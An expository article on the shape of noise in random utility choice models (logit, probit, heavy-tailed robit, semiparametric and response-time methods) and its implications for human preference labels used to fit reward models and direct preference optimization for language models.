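# The shape of noise in human choices, and what it implies for preference labels on language model outputs

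## What is preference noise, and how do choice models describe it?

Preference noise is the variation in people's choices that a model of their preferences leaves unexplained. Of two commuters with the same income and journey, one might take the bus and the other drive. A shopper might buy one brand of coffee one week and another the next, at the same prices. Economists who study travel and consumer behaviour treat this variation as random and assign a probability to each possible choice instead of predicting a single one. To do that, they have to make assumptions about the size of the noise and the shape of its distribution.

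Developers now make the same assumption when they train language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt. They show people two responses to one prompt, ask which is better, and fit a statistical model to the answers. They usually fit an old model from psychology and economics, in which the noise has one fixed shape. Economists have long tested that shape on travellers and shoppers, but we need separate evidence to know whether their findings also hold for people who rate language model responses.

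### The random utility model

In a random utility model each option has a utility, a number for how much a person would gain from it, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. The number has two parts. Systematic utility, written $V$, is the part that the analyst explains by observed features, such as the fare and the travel time of a bus. The error term, written $\varepsilon$, is everything else. For two options:

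$$U_1 = V_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad U_2 = V_2 + \varepsilon_2$$

The person chooses option 1 when $U_1 > U_2$, which is the same as $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < V_1 - V_2$. In words, option 1 wins unless the noise favours option 2 by more than the systematic advantage of option 1. The probability of that is

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = F(V_1 - V_2)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the error difference $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$: $F(x)$ is the probability that the difference falls below $x$. Statisticians call this curve the link function, because it turns a gap in utility into a choice probability. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noted that $F$ can be any cumulative distribution on the real line. Nothing in the idea of utility maximization picks one out, so the analyst has to.

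The usual pick is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with the cumulative function $\exp(-e^{-x})$. (Older papers, and some recent lecture notes, call it "Weibull".) Two independent Gumbel errors lead to a simple formula. Write $d$ for $V_1 - V_2$ and hold $\varepsilon_1$ fixed at some value $x$. Option 1 then wins if $\varepsilon_2$ lies below $x + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+d)})$. Averaging this over all values of $x$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and substituting $t = e^{-x}$ leaves an easy integral:

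$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t(1 + e^{-d})}\,dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

This is the logistic curve, and the model is the logit model. It extends to any number of options because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also Gumbel, as *Conditional Logit Models* (Heckman, 2023) points out. The best of the rival options therefore behaves like a single rival, and the probability of choosing option $i$ is $e^{V_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V_j}$ over all the options.

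Normal errors give the probit model. If each error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two are independent, their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution. With three or more options there is no such short formula. McFadden judged in 1976 that numerical evaluation was elementary for three options, costly for four or five and prohibitive beyond that. The early appeal of Gumbel errors owed a good deal to this arithmetic, and much less to any evidence about how people's errors fall.

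For a utility gap of one, $d = 1$, the logit probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The probit probability depends on how the errors are scaled. If each option's error is normal with standard deviation one, it is $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76%. *Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides by Koyejo, uses the common convention that the error difference itself is standard normal, which gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. A fairer comparison gives the normal errors the same standard deviation as the Gumbel errors, about 1.28. The probit probability is then 71%, two points from the logit figure, and the two curves nearly coincide over the middle of the range. Utility estimates from the two models aren't meaningfully comparable until they are on the same scale.

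### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea is older than the economics. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two specimens of handwriting, on several occasions does not always give the same answer. He proposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, and that the strength of the reaction fluctuates around a most common value. The standard deviation of these fluctuations he called the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". His law, in modern notation, is

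$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, corresponding to $V_1$ and $V_2$. $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, under a normal curve, to the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1. The dispersions are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes $r$ positive, while contrast between the specimens lowers $r$. With equal dispersions and no correlation, the law reduces to the probit formula solved for $S_1 - S_2$.

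Thurstone defined his scale so that the noise would be normal, and did not claim to have discovered that it was. He wrote that a rectangular distribution leads to proportions of judgments that disagree grossly with experimental data, and he suggested trying triangular and other shapes to see whether the normal curve fits best.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version for pairs in 1952. Seven years later, the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general logit formula without error terms. As Rodríguez explains in his notes on the model, Luce required only that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. This requirement doesn't restrict choices between only two options, but it is strong when there are many, since a new option that closely resembles an old one ought to draw most of its support from that one.

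McFadden (1972) derived the formula from a population of people who each maximize utility, in a working paper titled *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* that became a book chapter in 1974. He used such models to forecast demand for the Bay Area's rapid transit system before it opened. He later explained in Access Magazine that tastes vary across the population, and that the costs and other attributes of the options determine the point at which people switch from one to another.

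When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded McFadden the economics prize, it explained in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) how his view of choice differed from that of psychologists. Psychologists had treated each person's choices as probabilistic, while McFadden treated them as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. Both views use the same formulas but interpret the error term differently.

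### Three sources of noise

Three separate things end up in the error term, and people use the word "noise" for all of them.

One source of preference noise is variation within a person, which is the kind Thurstone had in mind. The same annotator, given the same two responses a week apart, may reverse the judgment because their attention or mood has changed, or because the responses are so close that small things decide the choice.

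People also differ in their tastes, which economists call taste heterogeneity. Some travellers, for example, mind a long walk to the station more than others do. Even if each traveller is perfectly consistent, their choices will look noisy to an analyst who fits one set of tastes to everybody.

The remaining source of noise is features that the analyst did not observe. A travel survey may record fare and journey time but not that the bus was crowded or that the commuter had a heavy parcel, though the commuter knew both and chose accordingly. In *Discrete Choice Models with Alternate Kernel Error Distributions*, Paleti (2019) writes that the error term includes omitted attributes of the options and of the decision-maker, imperfect information, and mistakes in the utility function.

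A single round of choices cannot separate the first two. If 70% of a group choose response A over response B, every member might have a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70% of them might always choose A and the other 30% always B. *Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) gives both readings of a choice probability, as the share of a population and as one person's own chance. Asking everyone a second time would tell them apart. In the divided group, all the answers would match the first round. If each person had a 70% chance of choosing A and their two answers were independent, only 58% would match (0.7² + 0.3²).

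What an analyst can learn about noise therefore depends on how the data came about.

| Kind of data | Variation within a person | Differences between people | Unobserved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person judges the same pair many times | Yes | No | Only those that change between occasions |
| Many people judge the same pair once each | Yes | Yes | Only those of the person or the occasion |
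| Many people each make one choice, from options that vary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each person makes several different choices | Yes | Yes, and the lasting ones can be estimated | Yes |

Thurstone recognized the difference between the first row and the second. He defined his scale so that a single observer's noise was normal, but for a group of judges he had to assume normality. He thought this assumption reasonable for handwriting as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. A panel in which half the members like long answers and half dislike them would be split in this way, and the distribution of its opinions could have two peaks instead of the normal curve's one.

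The later review *Dissecting the random component of utility* breaks the error term down further, into a sum of several variances, of which unobserved differences between people are only one. It warns against treating all variation in estimated tastes as real variation in tastes.

### Tails, skew and noise scale

The tails of a distribution are its far ends. When they are heavy, extreme errors occur more often than under a normal distribution, and people occasionally choose a clearly worse option. If four link functions are scaled so that each gives the worse option a 27% chance at a utility gap of one, their predictions differ widely at a gap of five. The worse option then wins about one time in 1,000 with a normal link, about one in 150 with the logistic link, and about one in 14 with the link from the Cauchy distribution, a very heavy-tailed curve that McFadden wrote out beside the logit.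 With a uniform distribution, the link is a straight line, and the worse option has no chance once the gap passes 2.2.

Skew is asymmetry, a longer tail on one side than on the other. The normal distribution has no skew, with 2.3% of errors more than two standard deviations above the mean and 2.3% as far below. The Gumbel distribution has a long right tail, with 4.2% of errors more than two standard deviations above the mean and only 0.07% as far below. An option with a Gumbel error is sometimes much better than its observed features suggest and almost never much worse. In a choice between two options, the difference between the errors is symmetric if both come independently from the same distribution, however skewed. This is why two Gumbel errors produce a symmetric logistic curve. The difference can be skewed only when the two errors have different distributions or depend on each other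 asymmetrically.

Noise scale is the spread of the errors relative to the gaps in utility. At a gap of one, the standard logit probability is 73%. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors lowers it to 62%, and halving the standard deviation raises it to 88%. Many papers report a "scale parameter", the number that multiplies utility inside the logit formula. According to the Royal Swedish Academy's account, this parameter is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a high scale parameter means little noise. As it grows without limit, the probability that the person picks the option with the highest systematic utility approaches 100%. Only the ratio of gap to spread enters the formula, so choice data can't distinguish small gaps with little noise from large gaps with much noise.

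The noise scale can differ between options. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through a case with three specimens, A, B and C, whose dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If B lies 1 unit above A on the scale and C lies 1.5 units above B, then 71% of judgments favour B over A, and 71% favour C over B. An analyst who assumed equal dispersions would conclude that the two gaps were the same size, although the second is 50% larger. Econometricians use the term heteroskedasticity for noise whose scale differs between options, tasks or people.

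### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label is an annotator's record of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models with human feedback shows several ways of collecting one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. For early versions of its model Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie, so every annotator had to lean one way. ChatGPT has shown its ordinary users two answers side by side. Paid annotators also work from written instructions on what counts as helpful, truthful or harmless. These can run to many pages, and outsiders rarely see them. Almost all developers then reduce the annotator's answer to a single bit, marking one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". This gives strong and faint preferences the same label and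 removes a direct hint about the size of the utility gap.

Developers commonly use the labels to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The score takes the place of systematic utility in the Bradley-Terry model, which is the logit model for pairs:

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula, which is called maximizing the log-likelihood. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It replaces the score with $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the language model in training assigns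 to response $y$ given prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen starting copy, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. The replacement works because, when a language model maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting, the reward equals this new score plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The developers put the difference between the two responses' new scores into the same logistic curve and adjust the language model itself to fit the labels.

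In their standard form, both methods apply one curve, with one noise scale, to every annotator and every pair. Koyejo observes that most machine-learning applications pool the model across individuals in this way. If each pair gets a single label from one of many annotators, the data mix all three sources of noise. The network's input is the full text of both responses, so it omits fewer features than a travel survey does, but it doesn't include what the annotator knew about the subject or how carefully the annotator read.

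## Can choice data reveal the shape of the noise?

The share of people who choose one option over another determines only one point on the noise distribution. If 70% of choices go to option $x$ over option $y$, then the utility of $x$ minus the utility of $y$, with noise included, is positive 70% of the time. The choices don't show how far above zero this difference usually is, or how far below zero it is in the other 30%. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) formally states a result that specialists know well but rarely write down, which is that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options without assumptions about the noise. People may choose $x$ more than half the time even though $y$ has the higher utility.

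### When the majority choice has the lower utility

A commuter chooses between the car and the bus every working day. On four days out of five, the bus is better by 0.5 units of utility. On the fifth, the commuter has a heavy load to carry, and the car is better by 4.5. The car's systematic utility advantage is its average advantage over the week, (4.5 − 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.5. The noise is each day's difference from that average, which is 1 in favour of the bus on four days and 4 in favour of the car on the fifth, and so averages zero.

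An analyst who records only the choices sees people choose the bus 80% of the time. A logit model converts that share into a utility advantage of ln 4, or 1.39, for the bus, so even the sign of the estimate is wrong. The example uses two-valued noise to keep the arithmetic short, but a smooth distribution with a long tail on the car's side would produce the same error.

This kind of skew can arise even when no one builds it into the model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person who chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. The person values an amount $m$ at $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures appetite for risk and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person prefers the safe option whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the lottery's value is at most 0.83 below that of the safe option and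 up to 2.31 above it, and on average it is 0.05 higher.

Both cases depend on reading "higher utility" as "higher on average". The choices alone are enough to tell which option the commuter prefers on most days. The average matters when adding up gains and losses, for instance to decide whether the commuter would be better off with a bus pass or a parking permit.

Both also need noise that affects the two options differently. If the error difference is symmetric, as logit and probit models assume, the option chosen more often has the higher utility, but choices between a single pair of options cannot confirm the symmetry. Assumptions about noise can change what a study finds. Buschena and Zilberman reached different conclusions about theories of risky choice from the same data set, depending on whether they let the noise scale vary.

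### What three options add

More pairs help if the same link function $F$ applies to all of them, because the utility gaps must then add up. Suppose people choose A over B, and B over C, 75% of the time. Under one symmetric link the two gaps are equal, so the gap between A and C is twice as large, and the predicted share choosing A over C depends on the link. With the logistic link, a 75% share means odds of 3 to 1. Doubling the gap squares the odds to 9 to 1, which is a 90% share. With the normal link, a 75% share corresponds to a gap of 0.6745 standard deviations, and doubling it gives a share of $\Phi(1.349)$, or 91.1%.

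Heavier tails give lower figures because large errors still reverse some choices when the gap is doubled. The table adds two heavy-tailed links, the Cauchy and the $t$-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The tails of this $t$-distribution are heavier than the logistic's and lighter than the Cauchy's.

| Link | Predicted share for A over C | Labels per pair to tell it from logit |
|---|---|---|
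| Normal (probit) | 0.911 | about 10,000 |
| Logistic (logit) | 0.900 | – |
| $t$ with 2 degrees of freedom | 0.878 | about 3,300 |
| Cauchy | 0.852 | about 830 |

The last column comes from a standard power calculation. Write $L(p) = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$ for the log of the odds. If the logit model is right, the quantity

$$T = L(\hat p_{AC}) - L(\hat p_{AB}) - L(\hat p_{BC})$$

is zero apart from sampling error, where each $\hat p$ is an observed share. With $n$ independent labels on each pair, its variance is about $21.8/n$. The table gives the $n$ at which an analyst who tests at the 5% level has an 80% chance of rejecting logit when the other link is true. Telling probit from logit takes some 30,000 labels over the three pairs, and telling Cauchy from logit about 2,500.

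A longer chain needs far fewer labels, since the links differ most at large gaps. If five options, A to E, each beat the next 75% of the time, then E beats A in 0.35% of comparisons under probit, 1.2% under logit, 4.1% under the $t$ link and 7.8% under Cauchy. Around 1,000 labels on each of the four adjacent pairs and on A against E would separate probit from logit. But slips matter at such low rates. If annotators answer 2% of the comparisons at random and the noise is otherwise normal, E beats A 1.3% of the time, which is almost the same as under logit.

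A failed prediction may also have causes other than the tails of the noise. Suppose the observed share for A over C is 85.2%, as the Cauchy link predicts. A logit model gives the same figure if the noise is 25% larger in that one comparison, perhaps because A and C differ in more respects and are harder to compare. Differences in taste can also make the prediction fail. If three quarters of a panel always rank A above B above C, and the rest always rank them the other way round, the shares for A over B, B over C and A over C are all 75%. No link that rises with the utility gap can produce that result, even though every member of the panel is perfectly consistent. The test therefore checks the shape of the link together with two other assumptions, a common noise scale and a single set of utilities for everyone.

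If the analyst leaves the link completely free, a single set of three options settles little. Any share for A over C above 75% fits some symmetric curve. With many options the position is better, and there is a neat argument for why. Suppose two analysts explain the same shares with different links and different utilities. The gaps in one account must then be an increasing function $m$ of the gaps in the other. In both accounts the gaps add up, so

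$$m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

for the gaps $u$ and $v$ that occur in the data. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, a work on training language models when the link is unknown, shows that with three or more responses per prompt and a rich enough spread of gaps, the only solutions are straight lines through zero. The two accounts can then differ only in their unit of utility. Additivity thus pins down the link and the utilities together, provided that one link really does apply everywhere.

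Choices between two options can't reveal skew in the noise if the same link $F$ applies to every pair in either order. The share choosing A over B and the share choosing B over A sum to one, so $F(-d) = 1 - F(d)$, which makes the link symmetric. To find skew, analysts need options that keep their identity from one choice to the next, such as the bus and the car, or choices among three or more options at a time.

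### Estimating utility when the link is unknown

Travel data cover many people who each face their own fares and journey times, so the same pair of options rarely appears hundreds of times. Econometricians therefore write systematic utility as a weighted sum of such features and estimate the weights. A semiparametric method keeps this formula for utility but assumes no formula for the noise.

Of these methods, Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator makes the weakest assumptions about the noise. For each candidate set of weights, it counts the people who chose the option with the higher systematic utility under those weights, and it selects the weights with the highest count. Its main assumption is that the difference in noise between the options has a median of zero, whatever the features. More than half the people then choose the option with the higher systematic utility, and the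 method works whatever the size of that majority.

Suppose 60% of travellers drive when the car saves ten minutes and costs $2 extra, and 40% drive when the same saving costs $3 extra. Leaving aside any liking for cars themselves, ten minutes must be worth between $2 and $3. This holds even if the noise is heavy-tailed, skewed, or twice as large at one price as at the other, because it depends only on whether each share is above or below 50%.

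The median assumption also avoids the negative result, but it does so by changing the question. With the median of the noise fixed at zero, the commuter's bus has the higher utility by definition, because it is better on most days. Maximum score cannot describe the noise. It produces relative weights, such as the value of a minute in dollars, but no choice probabilities.

This caution requires more data. *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (Horowitz, 1992) cites proofs that the maximum score estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, while the error of logit estimates shrinks with the square root. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many observations, compared with a hundred times as many for logit. Horowitz's version replaces the count of right and wrong predictions, which changes in jumps, with a smooth function.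 Its error shrinks faster as the sample grows, but it needs slightly stronger assumptions.

Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method estimates the link itself. For each candidate set of weights, it sorts the observations by utility gap and finds the rising step function of probabilities that makes the observed choices most likely. It then keeps the weights whose step function fits best. Roger Klein and Richard Spady (1993) replaced the step function with a local average, so the probability at a given gap is the share of people with similar gaps who chose the first option. Both methods give the analyst an estimated curve to plot beside the logistic one, which is about as close as choices alone come to showing the shape of the noise.

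Estimating the curve requires an assumption that maximum score does not need. Cosslett's method requires the noise to be independent of the features, while Klein and Spady's lets it vary only with the utility gap. If choices about long journeys are noisier than choices about short ones, the same utility gap gives different choice probabilities for each, and there is no single curve to estimate. The estimate is also least reliable at the ends of the curve. Few people face a choice between a very good option and a very bad one, and nearly all who do choose the same way, so the estimate there depends on a handful of answers.

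*Semiparametric Estimation of a Work-Trip Mode Choice Model* (Horowitz, 1993) compares four models of the choice between car and public transport for the journey to work, and the comparison could tell some of these failures apart. Two are probit models, one with the same weights for everyone and one with weights that vary between people. The third has a single unknown link function, and the fourth allows any pattern of heteroskedasticity. If the probit model with common weights disagrees with the unknown-link model, the noise is probably not normal. A disagreement between the unknown-link model and the heteroskedastic model suggests that the noise scale varies.

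The data covered 842 people in Washington, DC, in the late 1960s. That is a small sample for this purpose, since even the three-option example needs about 2,500 choices to tell a Cauchy link from a logistic one. Semiparametric methods also have computing problems that logit avoids. Wang (1995) complained that most of them can get stuck at several different "best" answers, and that more features or more data make this worse. In 2007, Florios and Skouras were still working on an exact way to compute maximum score estimates, using integer programming, a technique for optimizing over whole-number variables.

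### What response times add

The time a person takes to choose gives information about how far apart the options are in value, which the choice alone does not. People tend to decide quickly between something they like and something they don't, and slowly between near equals. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, gave subjects 27 choices about when to receive money and recorded how long each took. A model in which people decide faster when the difference in value is larger explained 54% of the variance in average decision time. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (2008), the same team inferred how people weigh present against future money from response times alone.

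Alós-Ferrer and colleagues built this regularity into the random utility model. Let $\Delta$ be the utility of $x$ minus the utility of $y$ on a given occasion, noise included. The person chooses $x$ if $\Delta$ is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and the choice takes time $r(|\Delta|)$. Apart from some technical conditions, $r$ can be any decreasing function, but it must be the same whichever option the person chooses.

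Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to $x$. Let $F_x(t)$ be the fraction of the choices of $x$ that the person makes within time $t$, and $F_y(t)$ the same for $y$. The theorem is that if

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then $x$ has at least as high a utility as $y$, whatever the distribution of the noise. Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ makes the condition easier to read. Set any deadline, and count the choices made before it: those for $y$ must never outnumber those for $x$. When $p$ is one half, choices of $y$ have to be slower across the board. As $p$ rises, they may be somewhat faster.

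To see why it works, fix a deadline $t$ and let $v$ be the gap that takes exactly that long to decide. Choices of $x$ made by the deadline are the occasions on which $\Delta$ was at least $v$, so $pF_x(t) = P(\Delta \ge v)$. In the same way, $(1-p)F_y(t) = P(\Delta \le -v)$. The condition therefore means that a gap of any given size occurs at least as often in favour of $x$ as in favour of $y$. The average of $\Delta$ is

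$$E[\Delta] = \int_0^\infty \left[P(\Delta \ge v) - P(\Delta \le -v)\right] dv,$$

and under the condition the expression in brackets is never negative. With noise that averages zero, $E[\Delta]$ is the difference in systematic utility, so that difference cannot be negative either.

The commuter with the heavy load shows why the condition is needed. On most days the commuter finds the bus only slightly better and chooses it slowly, but on the fifth day the car is obviously better and the choice is quick. By an early deadline, the car has 20% of all choices and the bus has none. The condition therefore fails for the bus, and the analyst avoids falsely concluding that the bus has the higher average utility. The analyst can't use the theorem to conclude that the car has the higher average utility either, because the bus is well ahead by a late deadline and the condition fails for the car too.

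If the noise is symmetric, as in logit and probit, and the assumption about response times holds, the option with the higher utility always satisfies the condition. Someone who believes in logit therefore gives up nothing by using it. The condition also provides a check on logit and probit, because if neither option satisfies it, either the noise is not symmetric or response speed does not track the utility gap in the assumed way.

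The published version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), applied the method to an existing experiment on snacks. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60% of the choices that varied between repetitions revealed a preference under the condition. With a limited number of repetitions, the two running counts can cross by chance, so the remaining choices don't prove that the noise is skewed.

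We can learn much less about tails from response times, because nobody knows $r$ exactly. An analyst who did could recover the whole distribution. Benkert and colleagues prove that a property of the noise can be inferred from the data if it stays the same under every distortion of the utility scale that the analyst's ignorance of $r$ allows. Whether large gaps favour $x$ more often than $y$ doesn't change under any stretching that treats the two options alike, but the heaviness of the tails can. If response time falls as one over the gap, a choice made ten times as fast reflects a gap ten times as large. If it falls as one over the square root of the gap, the same choice reflects a gap a hundred times as large, so the same response times imply far heavier tails.

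### How well response times predict choices

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a person usually picks both $a$ and $b$ over a reference snack $z$. Choices alone can't rank $a$ and $b$ unless the same link applies to both pairs. The method uses the time $\theta$ by which the person has chosen $a$ over $z$ on half of all occasions, including those when $z$ won. If the person chooses $a$ 80% of the time, $\theta$ is the time by which 62.5% of the choices of $a$ have been made. The gap that takes exactly $\theta$ to decide is the median gap, which equals the mean when noise is symmetric. The option with the shorter $\theta$ therefore has the higher utility. The noise distribution can differ between pairs, as long as the relation between gap and speed is the same.

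In the snack experiment, 31 subjects chose among 17 snacks. The 2021 paper used only the choices between each snack and the reference snack to predict the choices between the others. About 80% of the predictions were correct, compared with about 74% for a conventional logit model.

Most of that success comes from pairs that can be ranked without timing, because the person prefers $a$ to the reference and the reference to $b$. For the pairs that could be ranked only by timing, Benkert and colleagues found that about 65% of predictions were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose towards 100% as the difference in timing between the two options grew. They take this as a sign that the relation between gap and speed varies somewhat from pair to pair, which makes small differences in timing unreliable. People also differ in their general speed, which the analyst can correct for by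 dividing each time by the person's time on a neutral question. Long texts would need a further correction, since reading takes time regardless of the gap.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023), in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, repeated the exercise with lotteries in two experiments, where 60 and 30 people faced the same pairs many times. The response-time method predicted 76% and 72% of the choices correctly. The best of four standard models, which assume a formula for attitudes to risk and a distribution for the noise, predicted 60% and 59%. The comparison favored the response-time method because the standard models had no timing data. Their formula for risk may also have hurt their predictions as much as their noise distribution did.

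A second comparison in the same work tested how well the response-time method predicts how often people choose each lottery, instead of only which one they choose more often. To make these predictions, the method has to assume that the noise follows the same symmetric distribution, of unknown shape, for every pair of lotteries, and with that assumption it lost its advantage. In the first experiment, its predicted frequencies were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a standard model with normal noise. In the second, they were off by 26 points, compared with 19 for a model in which people's attitude to risk varies randomly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suspect that the method did worse because it assumes the noise has the same shape and scale for every pair, an assumption that logit and probit share.

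## Do real choices have heavier tails than logit and probit allow?

The usual argument for normal errors, and so against heavy tails, is that a sum of many separate influences tends towards a normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. Paleti objects that the theorem can fail when the influences are few, correlated or unlike one another. A single large influence, such as a rail strike or a car that won't start, may account for most of a commuter's error on some days.

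Econometricians test whether the noise in real choices has heavier tails than both probit and logit assume by fitting models that estimate how heavy the tails are.

### The robit model

The robit model replaces the normal distribution in probit with a $t$-distribution. For two options with a utility gap $d$,

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = F_\nu\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $F_\nu$ is the cumulative function of the $t$-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and $s$ is the noise scale. Low values of $\nu$ mean heavy tails, and the analyst estimates $\nu$ together with the utility weights. At $\nu = 1$ the $t$-distribution is the Cauchy, and above about 30 it is nearly normal. Dubey, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel*, put the closest match to the logistic distribution at about seven degrees of freedom.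 An estimate well below seven therefore suggests heavier tails than either standard model allows. With two degrees of freedom, about one error in 18 is more than five times the median size, compared with one in 120 under a logistic distribution.

There is another way to write a $t$-distributed error:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{s\,Z}{\sqrt{q}}, \qquad q \sim \frac{\chi^2_\nu}{\nu}$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $q$ is an independent positive variable with mean one. A robit error is therefore a normal error whose noise scale varies randomly from choice to choice. With two degrees of freedom, the noise scale is below $1.2s$ in half of all choices, above $4.4s$ in one in twenty, and above $10s$ in one in a hundred.

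The two descriptions give the same distribution, so we cannot use single choices to distinguish heavy-tailed noise from normal noise whose scale varies in this way. A low estimate of $\nu$ may mean that every traveller occasionally makes a wild choice, that some journeys are harder to judge than others, or that the sample pools people with different noise scales.

With more than two options, the analyst picks one as a base and models the error in each other option's comparison with it. *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues, 2020) uses two versions of the t-distributed error. The simpler one has a single $\nu$, and one draw of $q$ inflates or shrinks the noise in all the comparisons a traveller makes on a given trip. The generalized version gives each comparison its own $q$ and $\nu$, so the tails can be heavy for one option and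 light for another.

### How tails affect the fit

Suppose that one option has a systematic advantage of $m$ and a person chooses the other. The choice lowers the log-likelihood by $-\ln F(-m)$, which is the loss for that observation. When $m$ is large, and apart from constants and the units of $m$, the loss is roughly

- $m^2/2$ under probit,
- $m$ under logit,
- $\nu \ln m$ under a $t$-distribution.

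The first follows from the normal density, which shrinks like $e^{-m^2/2}$. The logistic tail shrinks like $e^{-m}$, and the tail of a $t$-distribution shrinks only like $m^{-\nu}$. The next table gives the exact losses when the worse option has a 27% chance of being chosen at a gap of one under all three links.

| Utility gap that the choice contradicts | Probit | Logit | $t$ with 2 degrees of freedom |
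|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

A choice that the model treats as a coin toss adds 0.69 to the log loss. A single choice against a gap of ten adds 31 times as much under probit, 14 times as much under logit and 7 times as much under the $t$-distribution. Maximum likelihood will therefore change a probit model's weights a good deal to make one such choice more probable, usually by shrinking them towards zero. The fitted model then understates how strongly most people respond to price or travel time.

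Peyhardi (2019), in *Robustness of Student link function in multinomial choice models*, worked out how strongly one odd choice can pull on an estimate. ("Student" is another name for the $t$-distribution.) The pull on a feature's weight is the feature's value times the slope of the loss. When the gap is large because the feature is large, as when one ticket costs far more than the other, the pull of a contrary choice grows with the square of the gap under probit and in proportion to the gap under logit. Under a $t$-distribution (robit), it levels off at a limit proportional to $\nu$.

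Krueger and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among four options, using t-distributed errors with two degrees of freedom. They then varied one feature of one option to see how closely each fitted model followed the true choice probabilities. In the worst case for probit, the distance between its curve and the true one was 0.310, compared with 0.048 for robit. When they gave the three comparisons different tails, with 5, 3 and 1 degrees of freedom, the single-$\nu$ robit model also misestimated the curve for the option with the heaviest tails, and only the generalized version recovered it.

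Dubey and colleagues simulated 3,000 households choosing where to live. When the true errors had two degrees of freedom, the normal model's estimates were off by 89% on average and the $t$ model's by 12%. Part of the 89% may be a difference in scale, since a normal model with a fixed variance has to shrink its weights to fit very large errors. With twelve degrees of freedom, the figures were 14% and 11%, so a normal model does little harm when the tails are only slightly heavy.

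Both simulations assume heavy tails, so they show the harm done by ignoring heavy tails but not how often they occur. A robit model gives less weight to choices that contradict a large gap between the options. This helps if those choices are accidents, but it loses useful information if they come from people who really do want the unpopular option.

### Travel in London

The best evidence from real choices comes from Krueger and colleagues, who fitted their models to 9,658 trips that 4,000 people made in London by walking, cycling, taking public transit or driving.

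| | Probit | Robit |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, trips used for fitting | −8,295.6 | −8,099.7 |
| Log-likelihood, test trips | −962.0 | −955.6 |

The robit model's estimate of $\nu$ was 2.23, far below the value of about seven that would match a logistic curve. Its log-likelihood on the trips used for fitting was 196 points higher, a very large gain for one extra parameter.

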